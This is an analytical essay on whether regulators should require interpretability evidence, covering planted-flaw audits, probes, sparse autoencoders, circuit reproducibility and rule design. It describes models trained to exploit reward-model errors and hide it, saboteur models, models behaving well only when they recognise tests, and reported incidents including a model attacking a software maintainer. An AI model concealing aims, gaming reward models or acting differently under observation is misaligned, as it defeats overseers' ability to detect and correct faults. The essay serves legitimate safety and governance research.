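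In the Opus 5 system card of 24 July, Anthropic repeated its judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to incidents that it and others had disclosed involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Looking for a planted fault

Before trusting a result that shows no faults, a regulator would want to know whether the investigators would have found one if it existed. The planted-flaw audit that Amodei described in 2025 was an early attempt to test this. Anthropic's alignment and interpretability researchers published it as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Jermyn, one of the researchers, says the aim was to study "systematic investigations into whether an AI is pursuing hidden objectives".

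The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a fairly general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the aim. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does not promise outside evaluators access to weights, so they might be as limited as the fourth team was.

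It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to the success. Some teams made good use of sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, where the invented documents revealed the model's hidden aim. In a follow-up comparison of eight techniques, analyzing training data and analyzing sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches helped only investigators who already had some idea of what to look for. If a hidden aim arose by accident, the training data might contain no documents that reveal it, because the aim could come from the combined effect of millions of examples that each look ordinary. Searching the data would then be much less useful, and nobody knows how well analyzing the features would work without it.

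Later exercises have involved more models, including the ten altered versions of Sonnet 3.5 and the three saboteurs built from Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, but the numbers are still small. An investigator who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still find all three about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. To claim a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence, a developer would need 29 successes in a row. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, which no number of trials can guarantee.

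### Readable neurons and the 2027 goal

When Anthropic's researchers first studied language models, they could immediately interpret a few neurons, the simplest units of a network, but Amodei recalls that the vast majority seemed to be an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They called this superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely to separate the mixed concepts.

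Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if researchers treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim, because a neuron could still serve one concept in one text and a different concept in another.

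If these findings hold for frontier models, they could make interpretability evidence easier to check. Two teams that train different sparse autoencoders on the same model may get different features, but neurons are part of the model itself, so a developer and an outside evaluator would at least be examining the same units. However, a list of what each neuron does would fall far short of explaining the model's goals.

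Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei imagined a checkup, something like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. He thought developers would use it before and after a change in training to see whether the change had fixed a fault, as doctors use MRI scans before and after a treatment. He expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models.

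The goal now looks unlikely to be met in that form. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of how serious the misalignment behind the 2026 cybersecurity incidents was. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding how networks work. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could help solve directly (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

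A more basic difficulty with the goal of detecting most of a model's problems is that nobody can count the problems that haven't been found, so the total is unknown. Researchers can plant a known number of faults in a model, or count the faults that incidents later reveal, but neither method gives the share of a new model's real faults that a scan would catch.

Anthropic is still interested in interpretability despite the change of direction. Lindsey argues that internal evidence is increasingly needed, because models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team now works on monitors that read internal activity directly, and on finding the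 causes of bad behaviour after it has happened. Investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

### Which safety claims the evidence can support

Interpretability evidence is strongest when it concerns a particular episode or test. A developer can use it to support the claim that a model recognised a test without mentioning it, or that a good score depended partly on that recognition. Both are claims that something is present, and a developer can test them by changing the relevant internal activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A claim that something is absent is much harder to support, because the tool may have missed it or been applied to the wrong texts.

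Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely in its models. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can make a strong argument if they would fail for different reasons. Evaluation awareness threatens both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models, since those models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes, and experiments that suppress the awareness are one of the few ways to check.

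Examining a model's internal activity on a sample of texts can reveal a pervasive fault but is likely to miss a very rare one. Suppose a fault is active in a fraction p of texts, and a developer examines n texts chosen at random with a tool that always detects the fault when it is active. The chance of missing the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault is active in one text in a hundred, examining 300 texts reduces that chance to about 5%. If it is active in one text in 100,000, perhaps because it needs an unusual kind of request, the chance is still 99.7%. Real tools sometimes fail to detect active faults, so the true chances of missing them would be higher.

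Anthropic makes a separate, more modest claim about severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, arguing only that the expected harm is low. Interpretability could strengthen that argument if a tool could find the fault in the weights, without needing an input that triggers it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders all read a model's activations as it processes an input, so for now the developer has to guess the right context first. A regulator could reasonably accept evidence from a model's internals that a fault is not widespread, if the developer had shown that its tools detect faults of that kind. It should not accept the same evidence as proof that the model has no hidden aim, or as an estimate of how often the model will do harm in use.

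## Are the methods too immature to mandate?

A regulator can accept evidence from a model's internals when a developer volunteers it, without requiring it from every developer. People who oppose a requirement usually call the methods immature, but they mean different things. Some doubt that anyone could specify what the law should require. Others think the findings are too unreliable, and a few think that a model's internals are the wrong place to look for danger. Better tools would satisfy the people worried about reliability, but not those who think regulators should watch what models do.

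### Writing the rule

Amodei raised the drafting problem in 2025, when he favoured disclosure over mandatory scans. It came up again that spring, while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a LessWrong post, urged safety researchers to send in comments, including on which "interpretability audits" should count as reducing systemic risk. Ariel, a commenter with experience of writing rules, replied that the code was supposed to set outcomes and mentioned evaluations mainly because the Act did. Ariel thought the code could not prescribe interpretability, and probably should not, because the techniques were not yet good enough to be mandatory.

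The commenter was almost certainly Ariel Gil, an engineer who co-founded the AI Standards Lab in 2023. The owner of the forum account Ariel_ mentions starting the project that became the Lab. Gil describes the Lab as a key contributor to the final code. Gil works on AI safety, so hostility to the field does not explain the objection.

Only half of Gil's comment concerns immaturity. The other half is that a code that sets outcomes would not prescribe a technique, even a perfect one. The post's author conceded that a duty to disclose interpretability methods would not be very useful in such a code at that stage, but hoped this would change.

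One reply is that a rule can specify what a developer must prove and leave the technique open. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools. An institution would state the exact claim it relies on, give its evidence, explain where the claim stops applying, and say what happens if the justification fails, such as a narrower use or a withdrawn claim. A frontier developer could similarly claim that its model's good behaviour in a sabotage test did not depend on recognising the test, name the model snapshot and texts it examined, and say how it would restrict the release if a reviewer rejected the claim.

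The regulator would still have to decide what counts as good evidence. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks agreed criteria for success more than it lacks methods. They concede that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that in one benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a model. They want researchers to show that a method outperforms such ordinary alternatives, works across different settings and random seeds, and does not damage the model's other abilities. A regulator could adopt those criteria today, but if no available method met them, a law that made release conditional on them would amount to a ban.

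### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks into parts and algorithms. He used to believe that this work was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a sufficiently clever deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal activity seems much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) calls this argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either.

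Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Ruling out deception also means proving a negative, and Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to do it. A reader commenting on his post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain.

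For safeguards against superintelligence, Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will meet that standard. For the systems that come before superintelligence, he wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, and he values interpretability because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. If a behavioural audit misses 20% of dangerous models, a probe misses 30%, and their failures are independent, only 6% get past both. But if the probe catches only models that the audit also catches, the developer still misses 20%.

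So Nanda's argument counts against a law that would treat a clean internal scan as sufficient, but not against one that required a scan alongside other tests, provided that somebody had checked whether the scan catches faults that the other tests miss. His later remarks are consistent with this. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. He also said that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he did not expect anything else to do so. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", but Nanda did not want people to conclude that they should massively cut investment in it.

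### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show how quickly a popular tool can fall out of favour. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's team was giving them lower priority. The team had tested whether the tools could do something useful that simpler methods could not, using the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. It trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

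Ordinary probes on the model's internal activity were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse on new prompts, so the reconstruction had probably lost information the task needed. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no single such concept.

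Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of sparse autoencoders' apparent successes with simpler methods, though they did not rule out other uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and only 9% of those features were recovered. The blogger agarriga offers a partial defence in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He discusses an experiment in which sparse autoencoders, with an AI system naming the features, seemed to work as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. He suspects the automatic naming was at fault and expects it to improve.

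Google DeepMind has not abandoned the tools. Its researchers found them helpful for noticing flaws in the harmful-intent data, such as formatting that gave away which prompts were harmful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his team admitted significant tactical errors in their 2024 research on the tools. They had measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activity with few features, without knowing how accurate a useful tool would need to be.

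If a 2024 law had required sparse autoencoders, it would have tied developers to a tool that a leading laboratory made a lower priority a year later. This is a good reason not to name techniques in a statute. But in the experiment behind the laboratory's decision, a simpler method that also uses the model's internals worked very well, so the result does not show that all interpretability methods are immature.

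### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

A regulator also needs a method to give roughly the same answer whoever uses it. As Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring and credit tools, to document "the general logic of the AI system". The Act does not require circuits. Mahale asked what would happen if a provider used one to meet the requirement and another competent analyst repeated the work using the same software with different, equally defensible settings.

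The test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a standard task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Finding the circuit means choosing which of the model's 32,491 internal connections account for this ability. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only options from published software. He publicly committed to the plan before the main run. The options gave 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score, so 7,561 produced a result.

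A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement specified whether the behaviour depended mainly on the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. The program produced nine different statements.

Mahale measures disagreement with a flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If *n_c* specifications produce statement *c*, and *N* is the total number, the flip rate is

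F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is "filable", or stable enough to submit. It uses the share held by the commonest statement, π* = max(n_c)/N. With a tolerance of α, the statement is filable if

π* ≥ 1 − α

Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and six attribute a behaviour to its early layers and four to its late layers. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − (6×5 + 4×3)/(10×9) = 48/90, or 53%. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analysts must make the most common statement, so a six-to-four split fails. An eight-to-two split would pass, although 36% of pairs would still disagree.

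In the experiment, statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of the results, short of even the loosest requirement of 80%. It placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. A provider could have filed either of these contradictory accounts and defended every step behind it, even without trying to pick the more flattering one.

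A standards body might try to solve the problem by setting one of the choices for everyone. The table shows how much disagreement Mahale found in each case.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Pairs that still disagree once it is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's match with the behaviour | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | How to switch off parts of the model | 70.1% |
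| Discovery objective | What the search for connections optimises | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | How high a circuit must score, which determines its size | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter prompts for comparison | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 72.3% |
| Seed | Which sample of prompts to use | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric helps most, and it still leaves 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

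The headline figure is partly a result of how the statements are worded, because they include a size label that automatically differs between a circuit of ten connections and one of ten thousand. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. That is much lower, but a regulator would still be uneasy if more than a quarter of pairs placed the same behaviour in different parts of the model.

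The circuits also did better than chance. Among circuits of equal size, the full statements disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly assembled circuits, so the method detects something real about the model. But a regulator could not fix the problem simply by requiring larger circuits. At 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs disagreed. At 5,000 or more, every circuit produced the same statement, but so did every random one, because circuits that large include nearly the whole model.

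One small, old model and one task are a narrow basis for a conclusion about frontier systems. Mahale acknowledges this and plans to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m. One metric also accepted almost every circuit while the other three rejected between 63% and 78%, so more than half of the pooled results came from that metric. The flip rate gives every defensible specification equal weight, but real analysts would probably choose from a few familiar defaults and agree more often, though their agreement might only reflect a shared habit.

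### When several explanations are valid

Analysts can disagree about how a model produces a behaviour even when each has done a sound experiment. Mahale builds on work by Méloux and co-authors, who concluded that a behaviour need not have a single explanation under the field's own criteria. One cause is redundancy. Suppose either of two parts of a model, A or B, can produce the right answer alone. An analyst who keeps only A finds that the behaviour survives and reports A as the circuit, while one who keeps only B reports B. A third removes one part at a time, sees no change and concludes that neither matters.

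Mukundan and colleagues describe the general problem. Let o be everything an investigator observes and z the hidden cause. The investigator can combine the observed pattern p(o) with any account q(z | o) of how the cause relates to it:

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Every choice of q fits the observations equally well, and collecting more observations of the same kind cannot show which is correct. If doctors record 1,000 cases of a disease, there could be 2,000 infections of which they detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. The health service would respond very differently to each. Only another kind of evidence, such as testing a random sample of the population, can distinguish the two cases.

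Interpretability researchers are better placed than epidemiologists here because they can intervene on the model as often as they like. Removing A and B together would immediately reveal the redundancy. But the median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and whether one circuit got a particular example right barely predicted whether the other did, so the circuits do not appear to be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

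These results cast most doubt on claims about where in a model a behaviour comes from. A safety regulator rarely needs to know that and is more likely to ask whether a model recognised a test. Two probes can weigh a model's activity quite differently and still flag the same transcripts. But probes also involve analytic choices, and Google DeepMind's team had to choose which layer to read and how to combine scores across a prompt. A regulator could ask a developer to list the defensible versions of its probe, run them all, and report how often the verdict changed. The same check would suit experiments that suppress a model's recognition of tests, since their results may depend on the example texts and the strength of the intervention. Until a developer has run this check, nobody knows whether its probe would do better than Mahale's circuits.

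Mahale's protocol spares regulators from having to decide which analytic choice is correct. But it measures only agreement, and ten analysts can agree because they all use the same faulty method, so a regulator would also want evidence that the method finds deliberately planted faults.

### Are a model's internals the wrong place to look?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes. If anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph, they write, the model could probably be far smaller. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which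 are often the risky ones.

Those who consider the methods too immature to mandate cite several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

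But Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and can amplify or suppress them. The experiments that subtract a model's representation of being tested work in much the same way. A regulator who took their advice would be wary of circuit analysis but would still want white-box access. Hendrycks has not softened his criticism since. When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, a commenter who was evidently Hendrycks thanked Nanda for explaining it publicly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

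Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind thinks researchers need to work out how an agent's intention to deceive relates to the computation a circuit performs before they use circuits to find deception. There may be no single pattern of activity that corresponds to deceiving someone. Smith allows that researchers might not need to resolve this question if they train a probe to detect one particular bad behaviour. This suggests that regulators should ask for evidence about specific conduct, such as concealing an error from a user, rather than about "deception" in general.

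Some critics would leave interpretability out altogether. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a forum essay, contends that other methods would probably serve each of its proposed uses better. Nanda himself suggests several alternatives, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the first model proceeds as if it had ruled out a test, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies. A commenter on his post added that even if researchers found a deceptive model by examining its internals, they might struggle to convince anyone else without showing bad behaviour. An agency that had to defend an order in court would face the same difficulty.

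I think the best reply to this came from another commenter, who argued that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into the models they use for experiments. A technique that works on a research model's answers may therefore fail on a commercial model's answers, and the commercial model's internal activity could reveal more than anything it writes.

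### Holding behavioural tests to the same standard

Behavioural tests would often fail the kind of check that Mahale applied to circuits. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases. According to Nanda and his team, the rate rose to roughly 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Both set-ups are defensible, but they support opposite answers about whether the model misbehaves. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' answers with their actions, it found that wording matters too.

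In a white paper on European AI standards, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say AI is hard to standardise partly because evaluation practices are immature and systems behave with some randomness. European legislators still required evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, so they evidently did not consider immaturity alone a reason to wait. Anyone who thinks immaturity should rule out requiring interpretability evidence needs to explain why it does not also rule out requiring behavioural tests.

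Regulators ultimately care about what a model does, so a behavioural test measures something close to the harm itself, while an internal finding needs a further argument to connect it to harm. Once a test has shown that a model can do something, results under different settings do not disprove it. Behavioural tests lose this advantage when a developer claims that a model will not do something, because both kinds of evidence then depend on which cases the developer tried.

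For claims like that, a majority rule can be dangerous. Suppose a developer runs 100 reasonable versions of a test and the model attacks an outsider in 15 of them. The statement "the model does not attack" holds in 85% of them, so it passes at a tolerance of 20% despite the 15 observed attacks. The same problem applies to internal evidence. If two out of ten analysts find signs that a model is concealing something, the regulator should find out what those two saw before accepting the conclusion of the other eight.

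## Should a rule ask companies to disclose what they do or to reach a set result?

A regulator that wanted evidence about a model's internals could name a test, set a score, demand a plan or ask only for a description of what the company does. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced much the same choice. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they target a company's planning, its actions or its outputs, which include harms such as pollution. A technology-based rule prescribes the action, such as a procedure or the use of certain equipment. A performance-based rule sets a standard for the output. A management-based rule targets the planning by making the company study its own risks and write procedures to control them. To keep bacteria out of meat, for example, a government could order plants to wash carcasses in a particular way,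 limit the Salmonella in product samples, or make each plant work out where contamination could enter and how to prevent it.

Prescribing a method works best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, because one method can suit all of them for years. A performance-based rule needs an output that the regulator can measure accurately at a reasonable cost. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management-based rule, but only if the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one and make companies follow it.

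They classify disclosure by its purpose rather than as a fourth type. If a government wants to inform the public, disclosure is the rule's goal, and the government still has to choose how to secure it, such as by requiring a standard label. They count disclosure as a simple management-based rule if the government wants managers to notice a problem and change their conduct. Amodei's 2025 proposal had both purposes.

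On these criteria, frontier AI seems to call for management-based rules. A hidden aim is an output that nobody can measure directly. Orgad and colleagues say it is "largely unsolved" whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public. The companies are few and fairly similar, but their technology changes within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also favour management-based rules for AI, because its uses and harms are too varied for one design standard or one test. They make an exception for narrow tasks. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, can be tested like any other brakes. A tool for detecting flaws in models also has a narrow task, so a regulator might be able to set a standard for the detector even though it could not set one for the whole model.

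### Naming the method

A rule that prescribed a method might read:

> Before releasing a model, a developer shall train a probe for deception on the agency's labelled examples and run it on the agency's test transcripts.

The developer would file the probe, the layer of the model it reads and its scores. An official with white-box access could rerun the probe and compare the scores, so compliance would be easy to check.

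If a rule prescribed a particular probe, every company could comply without anyone learning much. The probe might suit one model and not another, and developers would have little reason to look for a better one. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that the chosen method could soon look dated. An agency could revise its list of methods faster than a legislature could amend a statute, but it would still have to know which method was best for companies that understood their models better than it did.

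Coglianese and Crum accept prescriptive rules for well-understood problems, such as making a chatbot refer a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. Record-keeping may be the nearest equivalent in interpretability. A government could reasonably require developers to keep the model snapshots and test transcripts that an outsider would need to repeat an analysis, whatever method the developer used.

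### Setting a result

A performance-based clause might read:

> A developer shall show that its method of examining a model's internals misses fewer than 5% of the flaws that an independent body plants in copies of the model, and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of copies with harmless changes. It shall show each figure with 95% confidence.

The developer would file a verdict on each copy, and the independent body, which alone knew the answers, would count the mistakes. If a detector misses 5% of flaws, its chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95ⁿ. The regulator wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

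0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The detector must therefore catch all 59 flaws. Even a detector with a true miss rate of only 1% would fail this test about 45% of the time. The regulator can make the test fairer, without weakening the standard, by using more trials and allowing a few misses.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes |
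|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Testing the false alarm limit takes more models. To show with the same confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless copies, the developer would have to test 299 of them without a false alarm. Even the shortest version of the whole test would take 358 altered models, whereas the exercises in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* used ten or fewer.

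The trials also have to be independent. Fifty-nine models that all promote the same fictional dessert are closer to one trial than to 59. The regulator would have to count every attempt, too. A detector that misses exactly 5% of flaws has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-flaw test by luck, but if the company could take ten fresh tests and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 39%.

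Passing would not make the detector's alarms reliable. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a real flaw, and that the detector catches 95% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are flawed and the detector catches 95. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 sound models. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 49%

A rule that blocked every flagged model would stop about as many sound models as flawed ones. An alarm should lead to a closer investigation, preferably with a method that fails in different cases. A clean result would be more informative, cutting the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.05%. But these figures depend on how common flaws are, which nobody knows. The share of alarms that are correct would be 91% if one model in ten were flawed, but only 9% if one in a thousand were.

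### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these calculations assume that the detector works as well on natural flaws as on planted ones. The 95% confidence applies only to the kinds of flaw that the testers planted, and they can plant only flaws they have thought of. They usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a compact trace. A natural flaw could build up throughout training and become entangled with useful abilities, which could make it harder to detect. Detection could be harder still if the model had learned to conceal its flaw under pressure from earlier safety tests.

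Suppose half of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and the detector catches 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. It would catch 57.5% of natural flaws overall, yet still pass the test, because the test contains only planted flaws.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) raises a similar objection to AI safety tests in general, which is that a good score does not show how a model will perform after release. Governments hope the tests will work like crash tests for cars. But a car maker understands the physics well enough to explain why a crash in the laboratory resembles one on the road. AI developers have no comparable theory of neural networks, so they cannot explain why a flaw planted for a test would resemble a real one.

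A regulator could partly check the detector by testing it on natural flaws discovered after it was built. After an incident such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, the developer could run a detector built before the incident on the snapshot involved, mixed in with snapshots that had shown no such fault. There would be far fewer than 59 such cases, and all would involve flaws already seen in a model's behaviour. Still, a detector that passed on planted flaws but failed on most of these would not deserve much trust.

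The measured result also has to match how the developer uses the tool. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that interpretability methods could not correct language models' errors in a medical setting, even though the models' internal activity represented the relevant information almost perfectly. It recommends that regulators demand evidence that a tool helps people find and correct errors. It also suggests using a probe to flag likely errors for a person to review. A developer could rely on such a probe to get credit for detecting a flaw, but would need a separate test to show that it had removed the flaw.

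### Requiring a plan

A management-based clause would leave more to the company:

> A developer shall keep a written plan that lists the ways its model could conceal a dangerous fault, states how the developer will examine the model's internals for each one, and specifies which findings will delay a release. The developer shall follow the plan and record every departure from it.

The company would file the plan and later the records. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, shows roughly what the format could be. An official would judge whether the plan covered the main dangers and then compare it with what the company did.

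Since the 1990s, American food regulators have used a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), in which a plant identifies each stage where it can control contamination, sets a limit there, monitors it and corrects any breach. A frontier developer could treat the end of each training stage as a control point. If a probe for concealment scored above the developer's limit, training would stop until someone found out why.

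The early inspections went badly. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat plants continuously, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a plan was well designed. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

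Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not rule out other causes. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that found that foodborne illness fell after HACCP, and that toxic air pollution fell in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it.

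This is encouraging, but the Department of Agriculture also tested meat for Salmonella and E. coli, so it had some chance of noticing when a plan had failed. An AI regulator has no equivalent test for whether a model has a hidden aim, so it would depend more on its own judgement of the plan.

The regulator would have few plans to read. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, whereas the American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites. But the regulator would be short of people who could tell whether a probe was any good. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, but the meat inspectors' experience suggests that being on site is not enough. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's enforcement of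 its AI Act has already drawn criticism for its pace and resources.

A management-based rule also has to require the right combination of investigation and action, because requiring action alone can discourage investigation. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company voluntarily investigates a risk when the payoff it expects from acting on what it finds exceeds the cost of investigating. Suppose an internal examination costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault whose early repair saves the developer $20 million. The expected payoff is $2 million, so the developer investigates. Suppose a new rule then requires developers to delay a release when they find a serious danger, and there is a 10% chance of a finding that would force a delay costing $40 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $2 million, so the developer is better off not investigating.

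A law that imposed duties on companies only when they found something could therefore discourage interpretability work. The government would also have to require companies to examine their models, and see enough of that work to know that they had tried to find something.

### Accepting any method, or a listed one

The Validity Case that Mukundan and colleagues propose could become a clause that names no technique:

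> A developer shall show, by any adequate method, that its model's good behaviour in safety tests does not depend on recognising the tests.

One developer might file an experiment that suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. Another might file a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests and in real use. A reviewer would check whether the evidence supported the claim and, where possible, repeat part of the work. This clause would still apply if research methods changed, but "adequate" could come to mean whatever companies already did.

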